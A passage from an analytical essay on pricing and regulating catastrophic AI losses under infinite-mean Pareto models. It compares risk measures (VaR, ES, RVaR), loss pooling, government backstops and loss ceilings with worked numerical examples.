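| 1.5 | 21.5 | 34.2 | 38.5 | 51.2 | 64.6 |
| 1.1 | 66 | 124 | 152 | 250 | 724 |
| 1 | 100 | 200 | 256 | 465 | Infinite |
| 0.5 | 10,000 | 40,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | Infinite |

At α = 2, moving the upper level from 99.9% to 99.99% raises RVaR by a fifth, and RVaR cannot exceed 20 at any upper level. At α = 1, the same move nearly doubles it. At α = 0.5, the move multiplies RVaR by ten, from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and each additional nine would multiply it by ten again. When the mean is infinite, the choice of upper level largely determines RVaR, much as the floor under consumption determined the result in Weitzman's model. The regulator at least states this bound openly, as a probability, but could not use any loss record to determine whether 99.9% or 99.99% was the right choice.

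### Robustness and testing

Because a regulator never knows the true distribution of losses, Cont and colleagues study risk measurement procedures, which combine a method of estimating the distribution with a measure applied to the estimate. A procedure is robust if small changes in the data cause only small changes in the result. They find a conflict between robustness and subadditivity, the requirement that a combined position never needs more capital than its parts need separately. ES gives a less robust procedure than VaR calculated from past losses. A measure's sensitivity to the data also depends on how the analyst estimates the distribution.

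Suppose a firm has 1,000 recorded losses, the largest being $1 billion, and an error or a real disaster changes that entry to $100 billion. The 99% ES, the average of the ten largest losses, rises by $9.9 billion. The 99% VaR doesn't change because it is the eleventh largest loss. RVaR from 99% to 99.9% doesn't change either, because it averages only the second to the tenth largest.

Whether this counts in favour of VaR depends on whether the entry was an error. In *Comparative and qualitative robustness for law-invariant risk measures*, Krätschmer, Schied and Zähle (2012) argue that the classical notion of robustness is unsuitable for risk measurement and replace it with an index that reflects the trade-off between robustness and sensitivity to the tail. VaR and RVaR score infinity on this index, and ES scores 1, the maximum for a convex measure. VaR scores higher than ES only because it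 doesn't respond to the size of the most extreme losses.

Kou and Peng (2014), in *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk*, argue for median shortfall. They start from five axioms adapted from decision theory. For example, the measure should depend only on the distribution of losses, and it should never fall when losses rise. They add a statistical requirement called elicitability, which means that some scoring rule gives the true value the best average score. Squared error does this for the mean, and absolute error does it for the median. Such a rule lets a supervisor compare two forecasting models by scoring them against actual losses. Kou and Peng prove that only the mean and VaR, which includes median shortfall, satisfy all the requirements. ES and RVaR do not. When the loss has no finite mean, only VaR remains available.

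The usual scoring rule for VaR needs changing when the tail index α is 1 or less, because it penalizes a forecast in proportion to how far a loss exceeds it, and the average excess is then infinite. A supervisor can score the logarithms of losses instead, because the 99% quantile of the logarithm is the logarithm of the 99% quantile.

VaR is also simpler to test. Losses should exceed the 99% VaR in one period out of a hundred, and a supervisor can count how often they do. Kou and Peng knew of no equally direct test for ES. But this test needs a long record of losses. Banks have such a record for daily losses, but AI developers don't.

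Kou and Peng also compare how much the two measures depend on the choice of model. They fitted two models to daily returns on the S&P 500 share index from 1980 to 2012, one with normal shocks and one with fatter-tailed shocks, and forecast one-day losses on a $1 million portfolio. Switching to the fatter-tailed model raised the 99% ES by $4,317, or 18%, and the 99% median shortfall by about $3,070, or 14%. The gap between the two increases is modest because share returns have a finite mean. For the Pareto loss, lowering α from 1.5 to 1.1 raises ES elevenfold but median shortfall less than fourfold.

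They cite earlier work with Chris Heyde, which argued that capital rules in particular need robust measures because regulators enforce the rules by law. Two firms with the same business and slightly different models should not face very different requirements. This is a strong argument against ES near α = 1, but it gives less support to quantiles at very high levels, since the same change in α raises VaR at the 99.99% level from $464 million to $4.3 billion.

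Yuen, Stoev and Cooley (2020) stress in *Distributionally Robust Inference for Extreme Value-at-Risk* that robustness to a wrong model differs from robustness to outliers. Where data on extreme losses are scarce, they calculate the highest and lowest VaR that a portfolio could have under every pattern of dependence between its losses that fits a few known facts. Kou and Peng allow for a wrong model by calculating median shortfall under several models and taking the highest result, or the highest of several weighted averages of the results. For Pareto models with α of 1.5, 1.1 and 1, the highest 99% median shortfall is $200 million. Adding a model with α = 0.5 raises it to $40 billion, so the choice of models matters as much as the choice of measure.

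### Worst cases beyond the cutoff

Quantile measures can have the same value for very different risks. Suppose firm A has a 2% chance of losing $100 million in a year and otherwise loses nothing. Firm B also has a 2% chance of a loss, but in one year out of 2,000 the loss is $1 trillion instead of $100 million.

| Measure | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss | $2 million | $502 million |
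| 99% VaR | $100 million | $100 million |
| 99% median shortfall | $100 million | $100 million |
| RVaR, 99% to 99.9% | $100 million | $100 million |
| RVaR, 99% to 99.99% | $100 million | $40.5 billion |
| 99% ES | $100 million | $50.1 billion |

Three of the measures do not distinguish between the firms, and RVaR does so only if its upper level is above 99.95%. Kou and Peng reply that ES can also hide the size of the worst case. They construct a series of distributions in which the largest loss grows, its probability shrinks to match, and ES stays the same. Similarly, if firm B's disaster cost $1,000 trillion but were about a thousand times less likely, its ES would barely change. They are right, but ES would still show that firm B is far more dangerous than firm A, which the 99% VaR does not.

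A better defence is that VaR would at least differ between firms whose losses differ in scale, while an infinite ES is the same for all of them.

VaR can also penalize sensible pooling. Suppose each of two independent firms has a 0.9% chance of losing $1 billion, so each has a 99% VaR of zero. If they split all losses equally, each has a 1.8% chance of losing at least $500 million, and its 99% VaR rises to $500 million. Kou and Peng answer that a well-known textbook example of this kind disappears at confidence levels above 98%. But the problem can arise at any confidence level if, as here, each firm's chance of a loss is just below the cutoff.

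For independent Pareto losses with an infinite mean, VaR penalizes pooling at every confidence level, but Chen and colleagues show that the measure isn't at fault. A diversified portfolio of such losses is more likely than a concentrated one to exceed any given threshold, so every measure that rises with the chance of a larger loss gives the same verdict. They find that the penalty at a given confidence level remains if the losses are capped, provided the caps are high enough. (Whether pools can still work is a separate question.)

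### Hiding losses in subsidiaries

The most serious practical objection is that firms can move losses beyond the measured level. In *Solvency II, or How to Sweep the Downside Risk Under the Carpet*, Weber (2017) studies a company that splits itself into separately regulated subsidiaries and uses binding contracts to decide which of them bears each loss.

Suppose a company faces the Pareto loss with α = 1, whose 99.5% VaR is $200 million. The company creates two subsidiaries. The first agrees to bear the whole loss in the worst 0.5% of scenarios, and the second bears it in the next worst 0.5%. Each subsidiary bears a loss in only one scenario out of 200, so its 99.5% VaR is zero and it adds nothing to the capital required. The total requirement falls to the 99% VaR of the original loss, $100 million, although the company's actual losses haven't changed. Ten subsidiaries reduce it to the 95%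 VaR, $20 million. With 200, they cover every scenario, and the requirement falls to $1 million, the smallest loss possible.

The same manoeuvre works on RVaR, because it also excludes the very worst scenarios. With a range of 99% to 99.9%, using two subsidiaries cuts the requirement at α = 1 from $256 million to $189 million, and using ten cuts it to $71 million. The manoeuvre doesn't work on ES, which includes those scenarios.

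Paul Embrechts, Haiyan Liu and Ruodu Wang had already solved this problem for RVaR, the family that has VaR and ES as its limits. *Quantiles under ambiguity and risk sharing* (Liu and Wang, 2024) describes the problem as a firm allocating its total loss among subsidiaries that each face a VaR rule. According to Weber, Embrechts, Liu and Wang also showed that the cheapest way for the group to divide the loss is an equilibrium in a suitable market. Independent firms could therefore reach it by trading, without a parent company to direct them.

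Weber's result extends to losses with no upper limit, including those with an infinite mean, as long as they have a lower limit. It assumes that the regulator sets each subsidiary's requirement separately and adds them up, and that contracts can assign losses scenario by scenario. The method fails if the regulator calculates one requirement for the whole group, as Solvency II largely does. Weber doubts this is enough, since a company can place entities outside the regulator's reach. A group can also let a subsidiary default and leave outsiders with the loss, which a consolidated balance sheet doesn't show. He therefore suggests making the whole group jointly liable.

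He mainly recommends using a convex measure such as ES, but ES would be infinite here. For infinite-mean losses, a regulator would have to rely on group-wide requirements and joint liability instead. AI developers would probably find the exact contracts hard to write, because nobody can list the scenarios in advance. Putting a risky model in its own subsidiary is a cruder tactic that doesn't require such a list.

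### Ranking firms, triggering reviews and sizing a fund

Quantile measures can rank firms if the regulator checks several levels. Suppose one firm's losses follow a Pareto distribution with α = 1 and a minimum of $1 million, and another's follow one with α = 2 and a minimum of $20 million. At 99% the second firm looks riskier, with a VaR of $200 million against $100 million. At 99.9% the first does, with $1 billion against $632 million. The ranking depends on which level the regulator cares about, unless one firm has the higher VaR at every level. Chen and Wang suggest subtracting one firm's quantile from the other's at each level and averaging the differences. This can give a finite answer even if both means are infinite. For example, a firm that always loses $1 million more than another is rated $1 million worse.

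VaR is best suited to triggering reviews. A supervisor can set the trigger at a level low enough to test, such as the loss that a firm should exceed in one month out of 20. A single faulty record is unlikely to cause a false alarm, and a false alarm leads only to an inspection. But VaR also responds little to a single genuine disaster, so any very large loss should trigger a review by itself.

For sizing a compensation fund, VaR has a clear meaning that RVaR lacks. A fund equal to the 99.9% VaR can pay in full in 999 years out of 1,000. A fund equal to RVaR from 99% to 99.99% can do so in 99.8% of years if α is 1 and 99.9% if α is 0.5, so how often it can pay in full depends on the tail. Calculating the VaR still requires a good estimate of α. If a $1 billion fund meets the 99.9% standard at α = 1 but the true index is 0.5, losses would exceed the fund about one year in 32. The fund's rules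 would also have to specify who bears any excess.

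## The case for pools, public backstops and limits on the activity itself

A disaster on the scale of COVID-19 would cost far more than any AI developer owns. Insurance usually covers losses that would ruin a single firm from a common fund that many firms pay into, since few of them suffer a disaster in any one year. Several proposals would apply this idea to frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI systems. But a common fund normally works because the average of many losses is steadier than a single loss, and that is not true of losses with an infinite mean.

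### Proposals for sharing the losses

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, values insurance mainly as a way to prevent harm. Insured firms have less reason to be careful because someone else pays (moral hazard). But an insurer can charge risky firms more, monitor them, fund safety research and refuse to cover careless ones. Trout expects these measures to help most with catastrophic accidents that hurt outsiders, because market forces already give firms some reason to avoid harming their own customers.

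Insurers have a mixed record as regulators. Trout cites critics who say that insurers have underpriced risks to win market share or encouraged clients to tick boxes and hide information. He therefore favours a narrow mandate. Developers would have to insure against the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude, and one specialized insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders, would cover all the developers. The mandate would bar pure captives, insurers owned by the one company they cover, because a captive would neither spread a developer's losses nor judge the developer independently. Trout doubts that such a mutual would form unless governments intervened.

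Trout, who works for an AI insurance firm, is also the lead author of *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, which proposes a broader scheme. The paper estimates that a catastrophe costing in the low tens of billions of dollars would strain private insurers but not exceed their capacity, and that anything much larger would be almost uninsurable. Under the scheme, private insurers would cover the first layer of losses, and governments would supply most of the money for the largest losses. A developers' mutual, catastrophe bonds and a special liability regime could add capacity in between.

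The model for the mutual is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which American nuclear power companies own. Members of a mutual have reason to police one another because each pays for the others' accidents. They can also share the cost of safety research, which a single firm tends to neglect because its rivals would benefit too.

Shared residual liability, the title idea of Friedman's paper, would collect money from developers after a disaster. If a developer with $10 billion caused $50 billion of harm, the other developers would owe the remaining $40 billion. This amounts to a pool with no money set aside in advance, and it gives developers a similar reason to watch one another.

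Catastrophe bonds bring in money from outside the insurance industry. Investors place their principal in a trust and earn above-market interest, but they lose some or all of the principal if a specified disaster happens. The money is certain to be there when victims need it, which makes it expensive. Such bonds supply only about 0.5% of cyber insurance. Some advocates hope that bond prices would also show how likely investors think an AI disaster is. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* casts doubt on this, because developers know far more than investors do and someone would have to assess the risk before issuing a bond.

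### Why pooling can make large losses more likely

Suppose n firms agree to split all their losses equally, so that each bears the average of n losses instead of its own. For independent losses that follow the same Pareto distribution with α ≤ 1, the penalty for pooling that Chen and colleagues proved is then

P((X₁ + … + Xₙ)/n > x) > P(X₁ > x) for every x > 1.

With two firms and α = 1, the chance can be worked out exactly:

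P((X₁ + X₂)/2 > x) = 1/x + ln(2x − 1)/(2x²).

The first term is the chance that a single loss exceeds x, and the second is positive for every x above 1. If losses are measured in millions of dollars, joining the pool raises a firm's chance of bearing more than $10 million from 10% to 11.5%.

When two firms pool their losses equally, a single loss above 2x pushes the average above x. At α = 1, a loss above 2x is half as likely as a loss above x, but either firm might suffer it, so the two effects cancel. Two smaller losses can also add up to more than 2x, so pooling makes each firm more likely to bear a loss above x.

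The same reasoning gives an approximation for larger pools. When x is very high, the average of n losses exceeds x almost only when a single loss exceeds nx. Any of the n firms might suffer that loss, so the probability is about

n × (nx)^(−α) = n^(1−α) × x^(−α).

Pooling therefore multiplies the chance of a very large loss per member by n^(1−α).

| Tail index α | Pool of 5 | Pool of 100 |
|---|---|---|
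| 2 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| 1.5 | 0.45 | 0.1 |
| 1.1 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 10 |

With 100 members, pooling cuts a firm's chance of a very large loss tenfold at α = 1.5 and raises it tenfold at α = 0.5. In the second case, the chance of losing more than $1 trillion goes from 0.1% to 1%. But there are only a few frontier developers, so an AI mutual would be closer to the five-member column, where the multiplier ranges from 0.45 at α = 1.5 to 2.2 at α = 0.5. The theorem is therefore a weaker objection to an AI mutual than to a large insurance market, but the ordinary benefit of pooling is also small. At α = 1.1, pooling among five members reduces the chance of a very large loss by only 15%.

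Chen and colleagues looked for the effect in 1,274 marine losses from a French insurer and 10,915 bills for fighting wildfires in Alberta. They estimated a tail index of 0.92 for the marine losses and 0.85 for the wildfire costs, although the 95% confidence interval for the marine losses extends above 1. They then rescaled the marine losses to match the wildfire costs and added the two as independent risks. The value at risk (VaR) of the total was higher than the sum of the separate VaRs at levels up to about 98.5%. The result must eventually reverse at higher levels because any set of recorded losses has a maximum.

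### When the penalty disappears

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Diversification for infinite-mean Pareto models without risk aversion* that pooling independent, identically distributed losses with a finite mean cannot raise a member's exceedance probability at every threshold. Each member's mean loss is the area under their exceedance curve, and splitting losses equally doesn't change it, so pooling can't raise the curve everywhere. When the mean is finite, pooling makes small losses more common and very large ones rarer.

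The same paper shows that when the mean is infinite, each step towards a more equal split makes large losses more likely, so a partial pool does less harm than a complete one. The result also holds for disasters that follow rare triggering events, whether the triggers strike firms together or separately, provided that each firm is equally likely to suffer one. It also holds for one kind of positive dependence, in which a common shock makes all the losses larger.

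AI losses are likely to be dependent because, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. A defect in one model could cause losses at thousands of firms. If all members of a pool always suffered the same loss at the same time, the average loss would equal each member's own loss, and pooling would change nothing. Strong dependence would therefore remove most of the benefit of pooling at α = 1.5 and most of the penalty at α = 0.5.

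Firms' losses may also follow different distributions. For this case, Vincent (2026), in *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance*, compares a diversified portfolio with a single loss picked at random and gives conditions under which the portfolio is more likely to exceed any given threshold. He also shows that diversification always raises the chance of exceeding amounts close to zero, whether the mean is finite or infinite. Infinite-mean cases are unusual because this increase can extend to every threshold.

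A tail index (α) of 1 or less doesn't guarantee that a pool will do worse than separate firms. Liu and Mao (2026) show in *Risk diversification for infinitely divisible distributions* that two losses can have the same tail while only one of them carries this penalty for pooling at every threshold, because smaller losses matter too. They also construct a process of accumulating losses in which the penalty fails over short periods but holds over long ones. A regulator who estimated α at 0.8 could expect a pool to do worse in the far tail, but not necessarily at the amount of capital the pool holds or over a single year.

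A ceiling on losses matters most in practice. Chen and colleagues show that if no single loss can exceed c and n firms share losses equally, the penalty still applies when each firm holds capital of up to c/n. The pool's total capital is then at most c, the largest possible single loss.

Suppose five developers each hold $10 billion in capital and face independent annual Pareto losses with α = 1 and a minimum of $1 million. Each has a one-in-10,000 chance of a loss above its own capital. If they pool their capital and there is no ceiling on individual losses, the chance of losing more than the combined $50 billion is about the same. If no single loss could exceed $40 billion, exhausting the pool would take at least two very large losses in the same year, and the chance would fall to about one in 20 million. If the ceiling were $100 billion, one loss could still exhaust the pool, and the chance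 would again be about one in 10,000.

### Better for victims, worse for members

The theorem concerns what each member of the pool pays, but victims care about how much they can collect. For the same total capital and level of precaution, a pool never leaves more of the total harm unpaid than separate firms would, because one member's spare capital covers another's losses beyond its own capital. This holds whatever the tail index.

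Suppose one of the same five developers causes $40 billion of harm and the others cause none. Without a pool, the victims collect $10 billion. With a pool, they collect the full $40 billion, and each developer pays $8 billion. If the harm is $60 billion, the victims collect $50 billion with a pool instead of $10 billion, but all five developers fail instead of one.

Pool members pay for the victims' gain. If two firms each hold $1 billion of capital and α = 1, pooling raises each firm's expected payment from $7.9 million to $8.6 million a year, and the entire increase goes to victims. A regulator might therefore want a pool even when the mean loss is infinite, but firms would have no reason to join.

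Chen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by modeling a market in which each firm starts with one infinite-mean loss and can trade shares of it. In equilibrium, the firms may swap whole losses but never share them. If the losses instead have a finite mean and the firms measure risk by expected shortfall (ES), they can share all the losses proportionally in equilibrium. These results support Trout's view that a mutual for the most extreme AI risks would need a mandate.

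A mandatory pool would also weaken each developer's incentive to prevent harm. A developer that caused $5 billion of harm would lose $5 billion by itself but only $1 billion in a pool of five. The other four would pay the rest, so they would want to inspect its work, but rivals may be reluctant to let one another see their models. An independent insurer could do the inspections instead if it had the right to inspect and the expertise.

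Chen and colleagues extend their model to outside investors who start with no such losses, and find that both sides can gain if the investors are more willing to bear risk than the firms are. Each investor takes a small slice of one loss instead of a share in many. With α = 0.5, splitting a single loss among 100 investors cuts each investor's chance of losing more than a given amount to a tenth. As more investors enter the market, the price of cover falls and firms pass on more of their losses. This is an argument for catastrophe bonds and public backstops, since a government can spread one loss over millions of taxpayers.

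### The state as the top layer

If private capital can't cover the largest losses, one solution is to cap what private firms must pay and make the government responsible for the rest. The United States has done this for nuclear power under the Price-Anderson Act. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, ordinary insurers cover about the first $500 million of an accident, the nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government covers the layer above that. Electric utilities had refused to invest in nuclear plants until insurance limited their possible losses.

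The blueprint also reports that the scheme has earned the government a modest net profit. This is weak evidence that the government has charged enough, because no American reactor accident has led to claims anywhere near $13.5 billion. Cover that starts that high would be profitable in almost every year even if the premium were far too low. Private layers of this size would also be small for AI, since $13.5 billion is less than 0.1% of the $16 trillion estimate for COVID-19.

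The September 11 attacks showed what can happen to terrorism insurance when nobody has agreed on a backstop in advance. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* puts their cost at about $150 billion in 2026 dollars, including $42 billion for property and $14 billion for loss of life. Most of the rest came from frightened consumers and a weaker economy. Insurers began to exclude terrorism from their policies, so borrowers could no longer meet the insurance conditions in their bank loans. Airlines grounded aircraft and developers halted large building projects until the federal government stepped in.

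The Terrorism Risk Insurance Program then created a federal backstop, and private insurers returned to the market. According to the blueprint, the program is a straight subsidy, unlike the nuclear scheme, and there is evidence that it has caused moral hazard. No later attack in the United States has caused losses close to those of 2001, so this backstop has not been tested by a disaster on that scale either.

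A government would need to know the tail index to charge a fair premium for the top layer. For the Pareto loss with a minimum of $1 million, the expected annual cost of unlimited cover above $13.5 billion is about $17,000 at α = 1.5 and $3.9 million at α = 1.1, and at α = 1 it is infinite, so no finite premium is enough. A premium based on α = 1.5 would be less than 1/200 of the expected cost if α were actually 1.1.

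A limit on the public layer makes its cost finite. At α = 1, covering losses from $13.5 billion to $1 trillion costs $4.3 million a year, and raising the upper limit to $10 trillion adds $2.3 million. But the government would have to refuse to pay for harm above the limit, which would be hard after a disaster.

### Conditions on public cover and limits on developers

The main objection to capping private liability is that it subsidizes risk-taking. A cap, like limited capital, gives a developer no reason to limit how far a loss exceeds it. In the example with α = 1.1, the government would bear 35% of the total expected loss. Supporters of Price-Anderson credit it with helping nuclear power grow, and a backstop for AI would likewise lead companies to build and deploy more systems whose worst failures they wouldn't pay for.

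*Underwriting the Agent Economy* replies that governments already bear this risk. No government can credibly promise to withhold help after a catastrophe, so developers get some protection for free. A formal backstop would let the government demand something in return, such as premiums, security measures and more openness about how systems work. The government could also give insurers information that private evaluators couldn't produce themselves, such as summary results from its classified tests of whether an AI model helps people make biological weapons.

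This is a good argument for an explicit backstop over an implicit one, but only if the conditions reduce the danger. Premiums alone can't do that when the tail index α is close to 1, because small errors in estimating it change the fair price enormously. The government would have to rely on direct requirements, such as a developer licence that depends on outside testing and the ability to shut systems down quickly. Without such conditions, the cap would give developers cheaper protection and no new reason to be careful.

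Money is also useless if a disaster leaves nobody to compensate. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* accepts that no institution can insure against human extinction, though it suggests that insuring lesser disasters with similar causes might help control the risk. Restricting the most dangerous activities would control it more directly.

Limiting how large a single loss can become, for example by restricting how many power grids or banks can depend on one AI model, would be more practical than banning everything with an infinite expected loss. Such a ban would go too far, since the infinity is a property of a fitted statistical model. Limits on loss size can protect a pool far more effectively than extra capital. In the example with five developers, a $40 billion ceiling on each loss cut the pool's chance of running out of money to one in 20 million. Without the ceiling, the pool would need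 about $100 trillion of capital to be as safe.

Nobody has shown that a rule could guarantee such a ceiling for AI. Regulators can limit where a company deploys its model, but they have much less control over what criminals do with a stolen copy. Insurance wouldn't fill that gap, because insurers will always struggle to price or control criminal misuse, as the blueprint concedes.

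## Whether a ceiling on losses restores a usable average

The world's population and wealth limit the harm an AI system can do, even if no rule can, so even a loss that fits an infinite-mean model has a finite mean. Cirillo and Taleb (2016), in *Expected shortfall estimation for apparently infinite-mean models of operational risk*, therefore call such losses only "apparently" infinite-mean and argue that an analyst who includes this ceiling can calculate the average. Others accept that the ceiling exists but doubt that it helps much. Chen and colleagues warn that the answer often varies widely with the method used to cut off a fat tail or join a thinner one onto its far end.

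### How far the average moves with the ceiling

Take the Pareto loss again, with a minimum of $1 million, and count any loss above a ceiling H as exactly H. The exceedance curve is unchanged up to H and then drops to zero, so the mean is the area up to H:

E[min(X, H)] = 1 + ∫₁^H x^(−α) dx = 1 + (H^(1−α) − 1)/(1 − α), for α ≠ 1.

With losses capped at H, the mean is 1 + ln H at α = 1 and 2√H − 1 at α = 0.5. Expected shortfall (ES) is still the value at risk v times the mean, as it is without a ceiling, but the mean is calculated with H/v in place of H. At α = 1, for example, the 99% value at risk is 100, so the 99% ES is 100 × (1 + ln(H/100)).

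The table compares a ceiling of $1 trillion with one of $100 trillion, roughly the world's annual output. All results are in millions of dollars.

| Tail index α | Mean, $1 trillion ceiling | Mean, $100 trillion ceiling | 99% ES, $1 trillion ceiling | 99% ES, $100 trillion ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 64.4 | 64.6 |
| 1.1 | 8.5 | 9.4 | 473 | 565 |
| 1 | 14.8 | 19.4 | 1,020 | 1,480 |
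| 0.8 | 75 | 195 | 6,660 | 18,600 |
| 0.5 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 190,000 | 1,990,000 |

When the tail index α is near 1, the choice of ceiling matters little. Two regulators whose ceilings differed by a factor of 100 would set capital requirements less than 50% apart, and banking rules already allow many larger gaps between models. At α = 0.5, the same difference in ceilings changes both the mean and the expected shortfall about tenfold. When α is well below 1, the mean grows roughly in proportion to H^(1−α), where H is the ceiling, so the choice of ceiling largely determines the mean.

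A ceiling doesn't remove the need to estimate α. With H fixed at $100 trillion, lowering α from 1.1 to 0.8 multiplies the ES by 33, while raising the ceiling a hundredfold multiplies it by less than three at either value of α.

### Capping a loss and cutting off its distribution

The calculation above caps the loss, as an insurer does with a policy limit. The event may do more harm than H, but the party paying for it stops at H. An analyst can instead cut off the distribution (truncation), which makes losses above H impossible and spreads their probability over the smaller ones. The mean is then

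α/(1 − α) × (H^(1−α) − 1)/(1 − H^(−α)), for α ≠ 1,

which is exactly √H at α = 0.5. At α = 1 it is very close to ln H.

With a $1 trillion ceiling and α = 1, the mean is $13.8 million under truncation and $14.8 million under capping, so the choice of method matters little. At α = 0.5, switching from capping to truncation lowers the mean from $2 billion to $1 billion and the 99% ES from $190 billion to about $91 billion. Capping suits a limit on liability, and truncation suits a physical limit. A report that gives only the value of H doesn't show which method the analyst used. The terms can also mislead, since what Cirillo and Taleb call "hard truncation" of a bank's losses is capping.

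### The shadow mean

Both methods leave an abrupt break at H. Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, propose a smooth alternative, which begins by stretching the bounded loss Y into a variable with no upper limit:

Z = L − H × ln[(H − Y)/(H − L)],

where L is the smallest loss under study. If L is tiny compared with H, a loss of 1% of the ceiling hardly changes (Z is 1.005% of H). A loss of half the ceiling becomes 69% of H, a loss of 99% becomes 4.6 times H, and a loss equal to the ceiling becomes infinite.

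The analyst then fits a power-law tail to Z with the standard tools for unbounded extremes, which yields a tail index α and a scale σ. The last step converts the fitted tail back into losses that stop at H and averages them:

E[Y | Y > L] = L + (H − L) × e^(ασ/H) × (ασ/H)^α × Γ(1 − α, ασ/H).

Here L is the threshold above which the power law fits, and Γ is the upper incomplete gamma function, which spreadsheets and statistical packages can compute. Taleb and Cirillo call the result the shadow mean because it isn't visible in the data. It exists even when α is below 1.

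The shadow mean can be far above the average of the recorded losses. Cirillo and Taleb drew 1,000 losses from a truncated Pareto distribution with α = 0.8, a minimum of 100, a maximum of 100 million and a true mean of 5,940. The sample averaged only 3,516, though the average over 1,000 such samples was 5,882. Small samples tend to miss the largest losses, and here about 69% of the true mean comes from losses so large that fewer than one draw in 1,000 reaches them. The shadow mean accounts for these losses by extending the fitted tail up to the ceiling. It has been about 1.5 times the recorded average for large pandemics and 1.9 to 2.9 times for wars.

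In the same example, the shadow mean came to 5,922, within 0.3% of the true value, because two errors happened to offset each other. The fitted tail index was 0.82, slightly above the true 0.8, and putting 0.8 into the formula gives about 6,880, which is 16% too high.

The 1,000 draws also followed a straight line on a logarithmic plot, as an unbounded Pareto sample would. They did not show where the ceiling was, so H has to come from outside the data.

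### The shape of the tail near the ceiling

Even an agreed ceiling may not settle the average. Corral (2020), in *Finite-size scaling versus dual random variables and shadow moments*, criticizes the method that Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, applied to pandemics. His complaint is that nothing justifies this particular transformation. He kept their tail index, 0.617, and a ceiling equal to the world's population, about 8 billion, and changed only how the tail behaves as it approaches the ceiling. For pandemics with more than 200,000 deaths, the average was

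- 25.7 million deaths with the original transformation,
- 17.9 million with simple truncation,
- 3.8 million to 20 million with three variants of the transformation,
- 2.6 million to 16 million when the power law fades out exponentially, depending on where the fading begins.

The lowest figure comes from a tail that starts to fade at about 80 million deaths, which has nearly the same effect as lowering the ceiling. If that figure is excluded, the highest is still almost seven times the lowest.

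Taleb and Cirillo wrote that truncation gives a higher mean than their smooth method, especially when α is below 1. Corral found that it gives a lower mean, and the formulas confirm this. For the Pareto loss with α = 0.5 and a $1 trillion ceiling, the mean is $1 billion with truncation, about $1.8 billion with the smooth method and $2 billion with capping.

The smooth method squeezes all losses beyond 4.6 times H into the top 1% of the range. So at Corral's tail index, 39% of the pandemics that killed more than 63% of humanity would kill more than 99% of it. Corral calls the resulting shape unphysical. A similar shape might be reasonable for a disaster that nobody could stop past a certain point, but the method assumes it without evidence.

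Physicists usually handle such limits by letting the power law fade at a scale that depends on the size of the system. Corral prefers this approach, but he says the scale for epidemics is unknown and probably lies beyond the largest outbreak on record. He concludes that calculating the mean is pointless and that analysts should use other measures of risk. His case is strong for α around 0.6, but it goes too far for α near 1, where all three methods in the $1 trillion example give means between $13.8 million and $14.8 million.

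### When small changes in the ceiling don't matter

Cirillo and Taleb defend their method by showing that modest changes in the ceiling H have modest effects. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) raises the ceiling on war deaths from 7.2 billion to 9 billion, which increases the shadow mean by 9%, from 36.9 million to 40.4 million. The H^(1−α) rule predicts almost the same increase. Cirillo and Taleb also halved the ceiling on losses in one line of banking, from 100 billion to 50 billion. The 99% ES fell by 13%, and the 99% value at risk (VaR) hardly moved. They conclude that H affects what one learns from the data only if its order of magnitude changes.

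This defence is fair where people can measure the ceiling. Demographers know the world's population to within a few per cent, and a bank's accounts show roughly what it is worth. But the plausible ceilings on AI losses differ by many orders of magnitude.

### Ceilings on warming and on welfare

Climate economists have had a similar argument. In *Bounded uncertainty and climate change economics* (2010), Christopher Costello and co-authors put an upper limit on the temperature change itself. With that limit, society's willingness to pay to avoid warming can be finite even if the distribution below the limit is fat-tailed.

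In Pindyck's model, capping warming has the same effect as his cap on marginal utility, so the earlier formula still applies. Under the fat-tailed Pareto distribution with η = 2, the expected value of an extra unit of consumption is 12.8 if warming is capped at 10°C, 20.8 at 20°C and 39.3 at 50°C. Raising the ceiling fivefold therefore about triples the value. That is a large uncertainty, but physics may be able to narrow the range of possible ceilings. However, a limit on temperature keeps the expectation finite only if people at that temperature still have something to consume. If damages could destroy everything at 12°C, a ceiling of 20°C would leave the expectation infinite whenever η was high enough for the tail to matter.

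Weitzman described climate change as having "essentially unlimited downside liability". His λ, which sets the floor under consumption, resembles H in that each makes an infinite result finite but needs a value that someone must defend. H is easier to defend, because wealth and population are observable, while λ is a judgement about how bad the end of civilization would be. The result is also less sensitive to H than to λ. A tenfold rise in H multiplies the mean by about 1.6 at α = 0.8, while a tenfold rise in λ multiplied the floor's contribution by about 20 in the example with four observations.

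A ceiling on monetary losses doesn't make λ unnecessary, though. If the worst possible loss is revised from 99% of all consumption to 99.9%, the ceiling in dollars rises by less than 1%, but with η = 2, marginal utility at the ceiling rises a hundredfold. Anyone using Weitzman's measure of welfare would therefore have to account for the revision, even though an insurer could ignore it.

### Which ceiling to use for AI losses

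The lowest candidate for the ceiling is the value of the developer's assets. Cirillo and Taleb use this ceiling for banks, because a bank worth $10 billion is equally ruined by a loss of $10 billion or $15 billion. They state that it leaves out losses that spread to others, which are the losses that matter most for a capital rule. Capping losses at the firm's assets is therefore the right way to predict how its owners will behave, but it understates the danger they create. A developer with $10 billion would expect to pay $10.2 million a year at α = 1, about half of society's expected loss under a $100 trillion ceiling. At α = 0.5 it would expect to pay $199 million, or 1% of society's expected loss.

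Insured limits have a similar drawback, since they leave out losses that policies exclude or don't fully cover. They can also add up because, as Taleb and Cirillo point out, a reinsurer may hold many capped contracts on the same source of risk. If one flawed model triggered full payouts on 10,000 policies with limits of $10 million each, the insurers would owe $100 billion. To judge their solvency, insurers therefore need the combined limit on everything that could fail together, which they can calculate only if they know which models their customers use.

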